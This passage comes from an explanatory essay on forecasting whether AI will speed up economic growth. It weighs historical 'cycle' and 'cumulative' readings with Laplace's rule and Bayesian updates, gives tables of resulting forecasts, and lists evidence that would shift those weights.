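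Progress can also reveal that the goal was further away than it looked. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop hoped that ten people could make significant progress in two months. Kapoor and Narayanan plan to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into a warning system that shows when agents cross the threshold of ability needed to transform a field. They think crossing such thresholds is necessary for large effects but not always sufficient.

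### Putting a number on the disagreement

For the growth question, the five tests give mixed answers.

| Test | Answer for AI and growth |
|---|---|
| Does the driving quantity carry over? | Yes. Growth returned to about 2 percent, but machines kept the tasks they had taken over |
| Is there an independent reason for a threshold? | Yes, though it comes from models that nobody has tested in these conditions |
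| Can anyone measure the distance? | Only progress, not the distance left |
| Is something being used up? | Possibly the tasks that only people can do |
| Are the cases independent? | Partly. Computers and the internet, for example, depend on the same chips |

These answers support the cumulative reading, but people can still disagree about how strongly. A forecaster who is unsure can make a forecast under each reading and average the two.

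On the cycle reading, five technologies came and none sped up growth. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next one will is 1/7, or 14 percent. On the cumulative reading, assume a chance of 40 percent. Someone could reach that figure by accepting Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds and giving near-full automation this century a chance of 80 percent. Then

forecast = weight on cycle reading × 14% + weight on cumulative reading × 40%.

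The other two columns of the table show the estimate for the cycle reading under different assumptions. In one, the five technologies count as only three independent cases, which raises the estimate from 14 percent to 20 percent. In the other, the forecaster starts with a 1 in 100 chance that a given new technology speeds up growth, instead of Laplace's 1 in 2.

| Weight on cycle reading | Forecast | With three independent cases | Starting from 1 in 100 |
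|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17% | 22% | 5% |
| 60% | 25% | 28% | 17% |
| 10% | 37% | 38% | 36% |

Two people can agree on every fact about the five technologies and on both estimates, yet give forecasts of 17 and 37 percent only because they disagree about how relevant the old cases are. More cases of the same kind would not bring them much closer. If historians found five more technologies that had left growth unchanged, the chance on the cycle reading would fall to 8 percent, but the forecast of someone who gives this reading 10 percent of the weight would fall by less than one percentage point.

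People who agree on the weights can still reach different forecasts. Changing the starting chance lowers the forecast from 17 to 5 percent for someone who relies on the cycle reading. Raising the assumed 40 percent to 60 would add 18 points for someone who gives the cumulative reading 90 percent of the weight, but only 2 for someone who gives it 10 percent. The 14 percent also overstates the chance of explosive growth, because it covers any clear acceleration, including a rise in growth from 2 to 4 percent.

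The record of five technologies in a row that left growth unchanged should also affect the weight a forecaster gives each reading. Under the cycle reading, Laplace's rule gives that record only a 1 in 6 chance. It was almost certain under the cumulative reading, because none of the five could replace most human work. Someone who gave the cycle reading 90 percent before looking at the record should therefore give it 60 percent afterwards, since 0.9 × 1/6 is 0.15, and 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.10) is 60 percent. If the forecaster instead started with a 1 in 100 chance that any given technology would change growth, the record was likely under both readings, and the weight stays at about 90 percent.

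### Evidence that should shift the weights

Suppose a forecaster gives the cycle reading 60 percent of the weight, then learns something that is three times as likely if the cumulative reading is right as if the cycle reading is right. The weight on the cycle reading falls to 33 percent, and the forecast rises from 25 to 31 percent.

Several developments could have that effect. A company or industry might expand its output many times over by adding computing power but hardly any staff. The full cost of a digital worker, including supervision and any robot it needs, might fall below a human wage in many occupations. The signs that human tasks are running out, described in the section on jobs, would also count.

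Faster research would also matter, because the feedback in Erdil and Besiroglu's first route depends on it. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. This is only modest evidence, because people still supervised that work and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. A lasting rise in useful discoveries per researcher, measured by outsiders, would be much stronger evidence.

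Other findings would favour the cycle reading. AI might keep improving on tests for ten years while people use it for only a small share of working hours. Firms that adopt it heavily might grow no faster than their rivals. Robots and other systems that have to learn in the physical world might improve as slowly as self-driving cars did, leaving people with a large part of the economy's work.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes different tests for whether AI is breaking with the past. Two fit the growth question well: whether AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, and whether computing power, energy and data still limit them. Makrehchi also treats performance that keeps following simple trends as a sign of normal progress. This test is less reliable, because chess programs improved at a steady rate through the years when they overtook the best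 human players.
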